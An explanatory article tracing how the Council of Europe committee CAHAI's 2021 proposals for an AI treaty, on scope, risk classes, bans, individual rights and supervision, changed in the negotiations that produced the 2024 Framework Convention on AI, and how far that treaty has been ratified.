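# The Council of Europe's 2021 proposal for an AI treaty: CAHAI's "Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence"

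## How the document was written, adopted and passed on

The Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* is a 62-paragraph paper on what an international treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) should contain. A temporary committee of government representatives, the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), adopted it on 2 December 2021. The paper created no obligations and contained no draft articles. It served as the outline for negotiations that ended in May 2024 with the Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. This was the first binding treaty on AI between states. Some of CAHAI's proposals were included in the treaty, while others became voluntary guidance or were dropped during the talks.

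### The Council of Europe and its AI committee

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation based in Strasbourg. It was founded in 1949 and has 46 member states (47 until it expelled Russia in March 2022). It is separate from the European Union (EU), although every EU country belongs to it. It cannot legislate for its members, so it works largely through treaties. Governments negotiate a text, and each state then decides whether to ratify it and take on its obligations. The best-known of these treaties is the European Convention on Human Rights. The Committee of Ministers, made up of the member states' foreign ministers or their deputies, makes the organisation's decisions.

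On 11 September 2019 the Committee of Ministers instructed CAHAI to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible and what it could contain. The framework had to be based on the Council of Europe's existing standards on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. According to the organisation's *CAHAI* page, the 47 member governments took part in CAHAI's work alongside six observer states (Canada, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico and the United States), other international organisations, companies, researchers and civil society groups.

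CAHAI first examined whether a legal framework was feasible. The Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study*, which CAHAI adopted on 17 December 2020, concluded that existing human rights law applied to AI but left gaps, and that the Council of Europe should develop a legal response to fill them. Part of the reasoning was that AI differs from older technologies. A system that judges millions of people can harm thousands of them even if its error rate is close to zero, and many systems are so opaque that it is hard to establish who is responsible when something goes wrong.

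### Drafting and consultation

Three working groups prepared the Elements. The Legal Frameworks Group wrote chapters III to XI, on the proposed treaty, and the Policy Development Group wrote chapters XII and XIII, on further instruments. A Consultations and Outreach Group gathered outside opinion for both. According to a Council of Europe report on the February 2021 plenary, the full committee asked the two drafting groups that month to indicate, where possible, which elements suited a binding instrument, which suited a non-binding one, and why.

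The Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2021) of the outreach group's June meeting records that the legal group had split into seven sub-groups and merged the output of the first five into "Preliminary draft Model Provisions", in effect a mock-up of a treaty. The policy group was revising two longer papers, one on impact assessment and one on AI in the public sector, and planned to extract the key findings of the first for CAHAI's final package. The Elements, however, contain no model provisions. Chapters III to XI recommend what a treaty should cover and leave the wording to the negotiators.

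The consultation ran from 30 March to 9 May 2021 and was open only to institutions. The Council of Europe's *Draft analysis of the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation* (2021) counts 260 responses, 234 of them from Europe. Civil society sent 31% of the responses, governments and public administrations 28%, academia 20% and private business 19%. On how a treaty should define AI, 48.5% of respondents preferred a simple and technologically neutral definition, while 16.5% wanted no definition. *AI policy, message delivered* (2021), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil society organisation, summarises further results. Three quarters of respondents disagreed that self-regulation by companies prevents rights violations more efficiently than government regulation does. Of the respondents, 55% supported a full ban on AI systems proven to violate human rights or to undermine democracy or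 the rule of law, and 81% included impact assessments among their three preferred mechanisms.

Respondents selected themselves, so these figures reflect what interested organisations wanted and are a poor guide to wider European opinion. ECNL noted that civil society had become the largest group after "significant awareness raising efforts" by its own representatives. Official descriptions of the results were also sometimes imprecise. The draft analysis described the 48.5% in favour of a neutral definition as a "vast majority". The outreach group concluded that there was no clear majority for or against prohibiting facial recognition in public spaces, although 53% of respondents supported a ban and 25% opposed it. Andrey Neznamov, the group's co-chair, told the June meeting that the analysis did not bind CAHAI and that the legal group would decide which issues to take up.

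Ministers had already signalled that they preferred a binding instrument. Gregor Strojin of Slovenia, who chaired CAHAI, told the same June meeting that foreign ministers had reaffirmed this aim at a Committee of Ministers session in Hamburg on 21 May 2021. The instrument would set out broad principles for AI, and sectoral instruments would complement it as necessary, though the ministers were "keeping an open mind". The organisation's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) had also called for a binding instrument while CAHAI was at work, possibly a convention open to non-member states. When CAHAI recommended such a treaty half a year later, it was adding detail to a plan that already had political backing.

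### The final plenary

CAHAI held its sixth and last plenary from 30 November to 2 December 2021. The Council of Europe's *Abridged Meeting Report and List of Decisions* (2021) shows that the agenda set aside part of the first afternoon, the whole second day and the third morning for finishing the text. The members then adopted it unanimously, and Russia made a statement for the record about chapters XII and XIII. The committee told its Secretariat to submit the document to the Committee of Ministers, which had it on the agenda for 16 February 2022.

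The 47 governments agreed unanimously, but a list of possible elements is much easier to agree on than treaty articles. The wording often reflects this. On civil liability, for example, CAHAI said only that it would be useful to examine the issue in more detail.

The plenary also decided that the Secretariat would pass the working groups' papers to CAHAI's successor and to other Council of Europe bodies as needed, but not to the general public. Material that was already public would stay on the website as far as possible. Withholding the papers makes it hard for outsiders to check how far the Elements depart from the legal group's model provisions, or what the members changed along the way.

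### One binding treaty for all sectors

The document has three parts. Part I gives the background and CAHAI's general remarks. Part II (chapters III to XI) contains the elements for a treaty, from its purpose, scope and definitions to supervision and co-operation between states. Part III (chapters XII and XIII) covers possible additional instruments: a model for assessing the impact of AI systems and complementary rules for the public sector.

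CAHAI's central recommendation was a "legally binding transversal instrument", meaning one treaty that covers AI across all sectors. It would set out general principles and specific legal norms, with requirements proportionate to the risk a system poses. Existing or future instruments for single sectors, binding or non-binding, could supply more detailed guidance. In the chapter on the public sector, for example, CAHAI proposed that the treaty contain general rules on the responsible use of AI in public administration, but left health care, education and social benefits to sectoral instruments. On elections, the treaty should take account of AI's influence on public opinion, while more specialised texts could cover micro-targeting and deepfakes.

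The first reason for a treaty of this kind was that AI's legal problems cross borders, since companies, researchers and the systems they build operate in many countries. CAHAI therefore wanted a treaty open to states outside Europe that shared the Council of Europe's standards. It expected wide membership to increase the treaty's effect and give industry and researchers equal conditions across countries.

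CAHAI's paper pointed to two precedents. The Budapest Convention on cybercrime had 66 Parties (states or organisations bound by the treaty) at the time and Convention 108 on data protection had 55, many of them outside the Council of Europe. These numbers show that distant states will join a treaty drafted in Strasbourg. They are weaker evidence of how quickly states will join, since the cybercrime treaty had been open for signature for twenty years by then and the data protection treaty for forty.

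CAHAI also argued that the treaty should consist of principles and norms, without detailed technical parameters. It should determine whether, and on what conditions, public and private organisations may develop and use AI systems that could endanger human rights, democracy or the rule of law. CAHAI wanted definitions to be precise enough for lawyers but abstract enough to stay valid as the technology changed, a concern it had already raised in the feasibility study. General principles probably make it easier for countries with different legal systems to join, but they also give each state more room to decide what they require of it.

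Lastly, CAHAI asked the drafters to take account of AI standards that the United Nations, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development were developing, and to tailor human rights rules to AI only where existing rules could not provide sufficient protection.

### From the Elements to the treaty

The Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) took over on 1 January 2022. Its terms of reference, in the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021), instructed it to negotiate an appropriate legal framework by 15 November 2023. They did not require a binding treaty, stating only that the framework "can be composed of" a binding transversal instrument and additional sectoral ones.

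Strojin presented the Elements to the CAI at its first plenary, in Rome on 4–6 April 2022. According to the Council of Europe's *List of Decisions* (2022), the CAI then unanimously recommended a legally binding instrument open to interested non-member states, and asked its chair to prepare a draft. The ministers welcomed this recommendation at their session in Turin in May and told their deputies to proceed "speedily", in the words of a Council of Europe summary of their decisions. The CAI received its formal instruction on 30 June 2022. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2022)414* (2022) quotes the decision, CM/Del/Dec(2022)1438/10.4, which called for a binding transversal "convention" or "framework convention" focused on general common principles.

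Five of the nine people who led the new committee, the CAI, had also sat on CAHAI's bureau. The CAI elected Thomas Schneider of Switzerland as chair and Strojin as vice-chair. The aim of a treaty with global reach also carried over. Bjørn Berge, the Council of Europe's Deputy Secretary General, told the Rome meeting that he hoped for a framework convention "just like the Budapest Convention", as quoted in Global Partners Digital's *Why the EU should reconsider its stance* (2022).

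The negotiations then produced the following texts:

| Date | Text |
|---|---|
| 30 June 2022 | June 2022 draft: the chair's first text, or "zero draft" |
| 6 January 2023 | January 2023 draft: the published "revised zero draft" |
| July 2023 | July 2023 draft: the text after the first reading |
| 18 December 2023 | December 2023 draft: the text after the second reading |
| 17 May 2024 | Framework Convention: the Committee of Ministers adopts the treaty |
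| 5 September 2024 | The treaty opens for signature in Vilnius, Lithuania |

The CAI first discussed the June 2022 draft on 21–23 September 2022, according to *Second Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), which had observer status. States from outside Europe took part early on. ICC's *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) lists the United States, Canada, Mexico and Israel among those attending in January 2023, and notes that the European Commission contributed actively. The Commission had asked EU governments in August 2022 for authority to negotiate on the EU's behalf because it saw a "very significant overlap" between the draft treaty and the EU's proposed AI Act.

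*Council of Europe Committee on AI completes a first reading*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), reported that the CAI finished its first reading, or pass through the whole draft, at its meeting of 31 May to 2 June 2023. In the December 2023 draft, the Council of Europe (2023) still warned that the text did not preclude the final outcome. By then the November deadline had passed. The third reading lasted until the CAI's tenth plenary in March 2024.

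### Where the treaty stands

Signing the Framework Convention does not bind a state, and the treaty is not yet in force. According to the Council of Europe, five signatories, including at least three of its member states, must ratify it first. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after three more months have passed.

The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* page listed 21 signatories and one ratification on 23 October 2026. The signatories are 15 Council of Europe member states, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine; five non-member states (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay); and the EU, which signed for its 27 members. Albania was the latest to sign, on 15 June 2026. Only the EU has ratified the convention, which it did on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial session in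 Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026).

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) calls the EU the treaty's first Party, though the treaty will not bind the EU until it enters into force. That requires four more ratifications, including three from Council of Europe member states. The EU does not count towards those three because it is not a member. If all four ratifications arrived in December 2026, the treaty would enter into force on 1 April 2027.

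The CAI held its final plenary in November 2025. Since 1 January 2026 its successor, the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET), has looked after the treaty and promoted its signature and ratification. According to the Council of Europe's *New Committee Established*, CDNET will do so until the treaty enters into force and the Parties set up their own conference.

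## Scope, risk classes and bans

Throughout the later drafts, negotiators disagreed over whether the treaty would bind companies as well as public bodies, and whether it would prohibit any uses of AI. In the Elements, CAHAI recommended a treaty covering the development, design and application of AI systems by both public and private actors. The treaty would focus on systems that could endanger human rights, democracy or the rule of law, and the negotiators could add exceptions where necessary.

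### Defence, national security and research

CAHAI firmly excluded only military AI from the proposed treaty, because the Council of Europe's Statute, its founding treaty, places national defence outside the organisation's remit. CAHAI left open whether the treaty could cover national security and "dual use" systems, meaning those with both civilian and military uses, and recommended only that negotiators consider the question further, bearing in mind "possible difficulties".

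The June 2022 draft, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), excluded systems used for national defence but had no general exemption for national security. It mentioned national security only as one of several grounds on which states could restrict certain procedural rights, such as human review of a decision. Commenting on the defence exclusion in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of Comments on the Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Japan questioned whether anyone could sharply separate intended uses at the design stage, given that AI is generally dual-use, and asked how national defence differed from national security.

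The negotiators took a long time to agree on how the treaty should treat national security. The Council of Europe's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (December 2023) still contained four competing clauses. Two would have exempted a Party from applying the treaty when it was protecting its "essential" national security interests. A third would have preserved its ability to take whatever measures it considered necessary, and the fourth would have let it restrict the application of particular provisions. All four required compliance with international law, including human rights law.

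Article 3 of the Framework Convention adopts the exemption without the word "essential", which makes it broader. A Party need not apply the treaty to activities related to protecting its national security interests, on the understanding that they comply with international law and respect its democratic institutions. The treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) adds that dual-use systems remain covered insofar as their intended use is unrelated to national security. Ordinary police work also remains covered unless national security interests are at stake. The exemption therefore depends on the purpose of an activity, not the type of system. Since the treaty does not define national security, governments will have considerable room to decide which activities are exempt.

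The treaty also excludes defence, as CAHAI expected, and some research. CAHAI had wanted the treaty to cover design and development, but the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (July 2023) exempted research and development unless testing or use could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The final text limits this exemption to systems that are not yet available for use. According to the explanatory report, a system that later becomes available should in principle comply with the treaty, including in how it was designed and developed.

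### From six definitions to one

CAHAI listed six terms that the treaty should define at a minimum: "artificial intelligence system", "lifecycle", "AI provider", "AI user", "AI subject" and "unlawful harm". It asked that the definitions be compatible with those in other AI instruments, but did not propose wording.

The June 2022 draft defined the first five terms. A provider was a person or body that developed an AI system, or had one developed, in order to put it into service. A user was a person or body using a system in its own name or under its authority. A bank that scored loan applicants with AI would have been a user, and the applicants would have been AI subjects because the system's decisions affected their rights or interests. The draft used the term "unlawful harm" in its articles but did not define it.

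The January 2023 draft, the Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), kept the same five terms. By July 2023 only "artificial intelligence system" remained. Stoyanova's legal analysis, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), connects this change to the treaty's substance. The terms "provider" and "user" had allowed the early drafts to regulate private actors directly, and "subject" had identified the people who would hold specific rights.

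The treaty's final definition of AI meets CAHAI's request for compatibility. The negotiators took it from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, which had revised its definition in November 2023. It describes a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The treaty also uses the word "lifecycle" throughout. It does not specify the stages of the lifecycle because they may change with the technology, but the explanatory report gives eight examples, from planning and design to retirement.

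### Companies and the private-actor declarations

The first two drafts expressly covered AI activities by both public and private actors. The July 2023 draft dropped that phrase and applied to any system with the potential to interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Stoyanova treats this as the end of direct regulation of private actors. The wording did not exclude companies, however, and five months later the negotiators were still choosing between three options:

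- Option A kept July's general wording.
- Option B applied the treaty to public authorities and those acting for them, and required only "appropriate steps" regarding other private entities.
- Option C covered everyone in principle, but let states address private-sector risks "progressively".

Governments' positions are hard to establish because the Council of Europe keeps them confidential. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* describes a back-and-forth between the European Commission, which insisted that the treaty not exclude private companies, and Canada, Japan and the United States. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, which published the leaked June 2022 draft, notes that several delegations called for private-sector coverage in their comments but the United Kingdom did not. Statewatch also describes that draft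 as covering only the public sector, but Article 4 plainly included private actors.

The final Article 3 is a compromise. Each Party must apply the treaty to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a benefits system for a ministry. Each Party must also "address risks and impacts" from other private actors in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, either by applying Chapters II to VI, which contain most of the substantive obligations, or by taking "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may change it at any time.

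In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed declarations from only three of the 21 signatories. The rest can wait until they ratify. Norway declared in 2024 that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors, without qualification. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" in 2025 but did not name any, so its declaration gives companies and citizens the least information about what to expect. The EU declared in 2026 that it would apply the same chapters to private actors that market, supply or use AI systems in the EU. It said it would do this through its AI Act, which it had already passed, and other EU laws may also contribute.

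The main argument for this flexibility is that it attracts more states. The Global Governance Institute notes that human rights treaties with more rigid provisions tend to get fewer ratifications. The explanatory report also cites the diversity of legal systems among the negotiating states, and its drafters expect Parties that choose "other measures" to develop their approaches over time. The evidence that flexibility attracts more states is mixed so far. Canada, Japan and the United States all signed, which they might not have done under stricter terms, but none has ratified.

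Critics object that the treaty protects people less well against companies than against governments. PACE had asked for an instrument "addressed to all stakeholders". It warmly welcomed the finished draft, but according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)* it also noted the unequal coverage and urged member states to apply the treaty fully to private actors when they ratified. In 2022 the European Commission against Racism and Intolerance (ECRI), a Council of Europe monitoring body, regretted that the June draft had stricter rules only for the public sector, since it considered private-sector discrimination no less frequent or damaging. Global Partners Digital's *First thoughts on the revised zero draft* (2023) expected that the treaty could "radically drive up protections on human rights" by providing a common framework, but the framework is less uniform when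 Parties choose different rules for companies.

The practical effect of this is uncertain. Stoyanova finds that the drafters lowered the level of protection, but that the two options in Article 3 are hard to tell apart. A Party that chooses "other measures" is still bound to address private-sector risks, and every Party must report on how it does so. The weak point is that the explanatory report accepts voluntary measures and states that new legislation is not necessarily required, so a government could try to meet its duty largely through industry commitments.

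### Risk classes

CAHAI wanted legal duties to increase in proportion to an AI system's risk. A few basic rules, such as transparency requirements, would apply to every system, because regulators need some information about a system before they can judge how risky it is. States would then use a method set out in the treaty to sort systems into classes such as "low risk", "high risk" and "unacceptable risk", with additional requirements for the higher classes. An initial review would decide whether a system needed a full impact assessment, which could in turn change the system's class.

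CAHAI asked for concrete, clear and objective criteria, and suggested that the treaty itself might need to include some of them. It did not define the boundaries between the classes or say which systems belonged in the low and high classes.

The June 2022 draft used two risk levels, "significant" and "unacceptable". It required providers and users of systems with significant risk to take "all necessary" measures to prevent or reduce that risk, and to keep records. An appendix was supposed to contain the methodology for identifying these systems, but it contained only the words "Under development". Sweden asked about the administrative burden, and why the draft required "all necessary" measures rather than, for instance, "sufficient" ones. The January 2023 draft used the word "sufficient" and no longer contained risk levels. The published drafts do not show whether Sweden's comment prompted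 either change.

The final treaty keeps proportionality but has no risk classes. Under Article 1, a Party's measures must be "graduated and differentiated" as necessary, depending on the severity and probability of harm. The explanatory report notes that Parties may set up risk categories in their own law, and the EU's AI Act already does so.

Stoyanova argues that the missing categories reflect the treaty's higher level of abstraction and do not necessarily weaken its obligations. This is plausible, since a general duty to manage risk can cover systems that a fixed list would miss. But CAHAI had wanted classes partly for legal certainty, and the treaty provides less of it. Two Parties could reach opposite conclusions about the risk of the same recruitment tool and both believe they were complying.

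### Conditions for a moratorium or ban

CAHAI used the phrase "red lines", but it did not propose to ban any particular system. It recommended that the treaty provide for the *possibility* of a full or partial moratorium or ban on systems that posed an unacceptable risk. States should consider using this power only under two conditions:

1. They had established objectively that the system's risk to human rights, democracy or the rule of law was unacceptable.
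2. After careful examination, they had found no other feasible and equally efficient measure for reducing that risk.

States would also need review procedures for lifting a ban once the risk had fallen far enough or suitable safeguards had become available. CAHAI wanted negotiators to consider the same possibility for the research and development of certain systems.

CAHAI named two kinds of AI system that might need particular attention. One was "some" systems that use biometrics (physical data such as faces or voices) to identify or categorise people or to infer their characteristics or emotions, especially where this leads to mass surveillance. The other was social scoring, or rating people on their behaviour, when it determines access to essential services. CAHAI allowed for "possible legitimate exceptions" even for these systems. Most respondents to the consultation had gone further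 and supported a full ban on systems proven to violate human rights.

The wording then changed as follows:

| Text | What states would have to do | When a ban would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Elements | Have the possibility of a moratorium or ban | Unacceptable risk, and no other feasible and equally efficient measure |
| June 2022 draft, Article 13 | Provide for this possibility in domestic law | Unacceptable risk, and no other measure available |
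| June 2022 draft, Article 14 | Ban three listed groups of practices | Always |
| January 2023 draft, Article 24 | Provide for the possibility of a moratorium or ban | A domestic authority considers it appropriate and necessary |
| July 2023 draft, Article 15 | Put in place mechanisms for a moratorium, a ban or other appropriate measures | Uses considered incompatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
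| December 2023 draft, Article 16 | Same as July, in square brackets (text not yet agreed) | Same as July |
| Framework Convention, Article 16 | Assess the need for a moratorium, a ban or other appropriate measures | The Party itself considers a use incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |

Article 13 of the June 2022 draft copied most of CAHAI's test but left out the words "feasible and equally efficient". This probably made a ban harder to justify, because any measure that reduced the risk could have been an argument against one. Under CAHAI's version, a state could still ban a system if the alternative safeguard was clearly less effective.

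Article 14 went much further than CAHAI had. It banned public authorities from using biometric AI "to identify, categorise or infer emotions of individuals". It also banned social scoring for essential services if the scoring led to unjustified or disproportionate treatment, or to unfavourable treatment in a context unrelated to the original data. Finally, it banned all other uses by public authorities that were incompatible with democratic values, had no legitimate aim and were not necessary in a democratic society.

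The biometric ban was poorly drafted. It could mean that authorities may not use biometrics to identify people at all, which would rule out automated passport gates. It could also mean only that they may not use biometrics to identify, categorise or infer *emotions*. The ban omitted CAHAI's qualifications about "some" systems and legitimate exceptions, and it did not apply to companies.

The next revision, the January 2023 draft, removed Article 14 without explanation and has no article on prohibited practices. It also lacks CAHAI's test, although it would still have required states to make bans legally possible. The July draft required "mechanisms" for a ban or for other appropriate measures. The final treaty lets a Party decide against a ban. The Party only has to *assess the need* for a ban or other measures, and only for uses that it itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy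 or the rule of law.

Parts of CAHAI's test reappear in the explanatory report. It advises Parties to consider bans only for unacceptable risks, suggests that they examine whether other measures could reduce the risk, calls for review procedures that allow a ban to be reversed, and stresses public consultation. This is only guidance, and the report describes itself as a non-authoritative interpretation of the treaty. Governments that favour bans therefore have more freedom than CAHAI's test would have given them, because the treaty does not require a Party to show that no equally good alternative is available before it prohibits something.

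### Reactions to the proposed bans

The comments from September 2022 suggest why outright bans were difficult to agree on. Malta thought that activities such as social scoring needed regulation, but not in a treaty on technology. It complained that the proposals restricted the use of AI in an activity and not the activity itself. Switzerland likewise wanted the treaty to address AI's harmful effects and not the technology itself. Sweden asked why the draft had singled out these systems. The accompanying commentary called them "a few examples", which suggested to Sweden that the list was not final. Japan considered Articles 13 and 14 too ambitious and doubted that states could implement them.

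Others wanted to keep the bans or make the rules more specific. ECRI welcomed the ban on social scoring because of the danger to vulnerable people. Türkiye found the whole draft too general. It pointed out that CAHAI's members had already debated these issues in detail, and asked the CAI to use that work, especially on risk levels and bans.

A reasonable reply to Malta's objection, based on the point about scale in CAHAI's feasibility study, is that automating an activity can turn a tolerable risk into a serious one. The final text still allows Malta's approach, since under Article 1 Parties can meet their obligations through general laws that apply regardless of the technology used.

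### An example: emotion recognition at a border

Suppose a border agency wants to use cameras and AI to infer from travellers' faces whether they are nervous, and to choose whom to question on that basis.

Under the Elements, this system would belong to a group that CAHAI had flagged for particular attention. The state would first assess its risk. If the risk was unacceptable and no equally effective safeguard was feasible, the state could ban the system, subject to later review. The state could instead conclude that the risk was acceptable, or that the use was a legitimate exception.

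Under the June 2022 draft, the agency could not have used the system. On either reading, Article 14 prohibited public authorities from inferring emotions, and the ban did not depend on a prior risk assessment. The draft also barred states from making reservations, so a government could not have joined the treaty while opting out of this ban.

The Framework Convention applies in full to the agency because it is a public authority, unless the screening relates to the protection of national security interests. The state must identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks to travellers' rights. If it considers the practice incompatible with human rights, it must also assess whether a ban or another measure is needed. If it does not consider the practice incompatible, Article 16 does not require it to consider a ban, but another Party could still prohibit the same system at its own border.

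## Principles, individual rights and supervision

CAHAI wanted the treaty to contain general principles for every AI system and rights that people could use when AI influenced a decision about them. Most of the principles are in the final treaty in some form, but several of the most specific rights are missing.

### Direct rights or duties on states

In the Elements, CAHAI, the Council of Europe's committee, warned that a treaty on AI could duplicate or fragment existing human rights law. If the treaty restated the right to privacy in slightly different words, for example, courts would have two versions of the same right, and governments could rely on whichever demanded less. CAHAI therefore wanted negotiators to adapt existing rights to AI only where necessary. It also recommended using the concept of human dignity, which states already accept as the basis of human rights.

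Where existing law fell short, the treaty could either give individuals direct rights, such as a right to have a human review a decision, or oblige states to introduce protective measures in their own law. CAHAI tended to favour combining the two, "where feasible and necessary", so that states would apply the treaty more uniformly.

A direct right makes clear what people can claim and leaves governments less room to dilute it. In countries where courts apply treaties directly, people might be able to rely on such a right even without a national law on it. A duty on states is better suited to tasks such as setting up a regulator, and each country can fit it into its own legal system, but people then depend on how well their government carries it out.

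The negotiators eventually framed the treaty as a set of duties on states. The substantive articles of the Framework Convention set out what each Party must do, and the Council of Europe's explanatory report states that no provision is intended to create new human rights. In the first two drafts, the opening article referred to the "principles, rules and rights" in the convention, while in the July 2023 draft it referred only to "principles and obligations". Even the early drafts expressed individual rights as duties, by requiring states to ensure that a right to human review existed.

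### Principles for all AI systems

Some of CAHAI's proposed minimum safeguards for all AI systems concerned discrimination and data. Developers should not build unjustified bias into their systems, and the use of AI should not have discriminatory effects. The treaty should also uphold gender equality and the rights of children and other vulnerable people. Data governance rules would help ensure that data were accurate, secure and representative enough for a system's purpose. A recruitment tool trained mostly on men's applications might fail the requirement for representative data.

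CAHAI also listed robustness, safety, cybersecurity and auditability (being able to check how a system works) as principles. It considered three further concepts to be of "paramount importance" for individual rights: transparency about systems and their use, explainability (being able to give understandable reasons for a system's output), and accountability for the results. It said that people should have the necessary level of oversight over AI systems throughout their lifecycles.

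CAHAI also wanted a provision on preventing "unlawful harm" from AI. It said researchers and developers should be free to work, within certain limits, as long as they considered safety and complied fully with human rights standards. To support innovation, the treaty would encourage states to set up "regulatory sandboxes", in which developers test AI systems under a regulator's supervision. It would also call on states to promote public debate about AI.

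The final treaty contains most of these principles, but often in weaker language. The Council of Europe's June 2022 draft required states to ensure "adequate" safety, security and data quality, whereas Article 12 of the treaty requires each Party to take measures "as appropriate" to *promote* reliability. Article 8 requires transparency and oversight, but explainability and human oversight appear only in the explanatory report. The treaty also drops the term "unlawful harm" and a separate principle on sustainability, which CAHAI had asked negotiators to consider.

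Some changes weakened the text, but Article 10 goes further than CAHAI's proposal on equality because Parties also undertake to adopt or maintain measures aimed at overcoming inequalities. Article 13 is close to what CAHAI requested on sandboxes. It only calls on Parties to enable them where appropriate, whereas the June 2022 draft would have made them compulsory.

### Safeguards for individuals

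CAHAI proposed safeguards for decisions that an AI system makes or informs, with stronger ones for the public sector. The public-sector rules would focus on law enforcement, the administration of justice and public administration, and would also cover private contractors acting for the state.

| Safeguard in the Elements | Where it would apply | Permitted exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Effective remedy before a national authority, such as a court | AI-assisted decisions, public or private, that affect legal rights or other significant interests | Exceptions in law that are necessary and proportionate in a democratic society |
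| Right to know that AI played a part in the decision | Same | Same |
| Right to know that one is interacting with AI and not a human | Same | Same |
| Right to choose a human in addition to or instead of AI | Same | Same |
| Mandatory right to human review | Public-sector decisions that AI makes or informs | "Competing legitimate overriding grounds" |
| Meaningful information about AI's role in a decision | Public authorities | "Competing legitimate overriding grounds" |
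| Protection of whistle-blowers (people who report wrongdoing) | AI systems that could harm human rights, democracy or the rule of law | Legitimate legal limits on disclosure |

The right to choose to deal with a human instead of an AI system is different from the right to human review. A person who chooses a human might speak to a clerk instead of a chatbot, but the clerk might have no power to change the outcome. In a human review, someone re-examines the decision itself.

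CAHAI did not specify who should carry out this review or whether the reviewer must be able to overturn the decision. Both details affect how well the right protects people. A reviewer offers little protection if they show what the explanatory report calls "automation bias", placing unjustified trust in a machine and confirming its output without questioning it.

The exceptions also vary in precision. Governments and courts already know the test of necessity and proportionality from human rights law. "Competing legitimate overriding grounds" is vaguer, and CAHAI did not require states to set out these grounds in law. The right to human review, probably the strongest safeguard on the list, therefore had one of the least precise exceptions. The general exception clause would also have covered the right to an effective remedy, although the public-sector chapter listed access to a remedy without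 exception.

### Democratic processes and civil liability

CAHAI accepted that AI could help more people participate in politics, but worried that it could also be used to interfere unlawfully or unduly in democratic processes. It asked negotiators to consider AI's influence on public opinion and possible "chilling effects", where people stop expressing themselves because they fear the consequences. It also drew attention to online platforms, since the concentration of economic power and data in private hands could undermine democracy. CAHAI said that parties and interest groups should have access to democratic processes on equal terms.

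Article 5 of the treaty covers much of this. Parties must take measures that "seek to" protect democratic institutions, fair access to public debate and people's ability to form opinions freely. The article does not mention the private entities that help shape public debate, which the Council of Europe's January 2023 draft would have required states to take into account. The treaty goes further than CAHAI suggested on manipulated content. CAHAI thought sectoral instruments could deal with deepfakes, but the transparency measures in Article 8 must also address the identification of AI-generated content. The explanatory report gives labelling and watermarking as examples.

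Civil liability determines who must pay compensation when an AI system causes damage. CAHAI thought that existing national law would generally cover this, but wanted to explore whether Parties needed a common basic approach. The first two drafts of the treaty required states to ensure "legal liability" for unlawful harm. From July 2023 the text referred only to accountability and responsibility. The explanatory report mentions civil liability as one way to provide accountability and responsibility, so compensation rules can still differ between Parties.

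### Supervision

CAHAI recommended that the treaty oblige Parties to ensure effective compliance. It also asked negotiators to consider requiring independent and impartial national supervisory authorities with defined powers and enough expertise, money and staff. States would assist each other, including by exchanging data. A "committee of the parties" would support the treaty's implementation.

This committee became the Conference of the Parties under Article 23. It can recommend how to interpret the treaty, consider amendments, help settle disputes and hold public hearings. Its recommendations are not binding, and it cannot decide individual complaints or penalise a Party. CAHAI had not asked for such powers; it had referred only to the standard provisions in other Council of Europe treaties.

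Each Party must also report to the Conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The Council of Europe's December 2023 draft had no reporting duty, so the negotiators added it in the last few months of the talks. This is one of the clearer cases where the final stage strengthened the treaty.

### How four proposals changed

| Text | Human review | Choice of a human | Whistle-blowers | National supervision |
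|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elements | Right in the public sector | Right in both sectors | Protection | Independent authorities, for consideration |
| June 2022 draft | Right in both sectors | Option "where appropriate" | No provision | Independent authorities |
| January 2023 draft | Right in both sectors, if the decision affects human rights | Option "where appropriate" | No provision | Independent authorities |
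| July 2023 draft | General procedural guarantees | Option "where appropriate" | No provision | Independent "mechanisms" |
| December 2023 draft | General guarantees, with a reference to the importance of human review or oversight | No provision | Article in square brackets | Independent "mechanisms" |
| Framework Convention | General guarantees | No provision | No provision | Independent "mechanisms" |

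CAHAI had proposed a right to human review for the public sector, and Article 7 of the June 2022 draft extended it to private-sector decisions. The article covered decisions affecting people's human rights or their "legal rights and interests", but only if AI had made or *substantially* informed them. Article 20 of the January 2023 draft kept the right but limited it to decisions affecting human rights and fundamental freedoms.

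The right then disappeared from the Council of Europe's July 2023 draft. An asterisk marks the new article as a proposal by the chair that the committee had not yet discussed, so the draft does not show which governments, if any, had objected to the right. Cost may have been one reason, since a right to human review would have been expensive for banks and insurers that process many applications. According to Statewatch, the United Kingdom's comments on the June 2022 draft stressed the need to avoid unnecessary burdens on companies.

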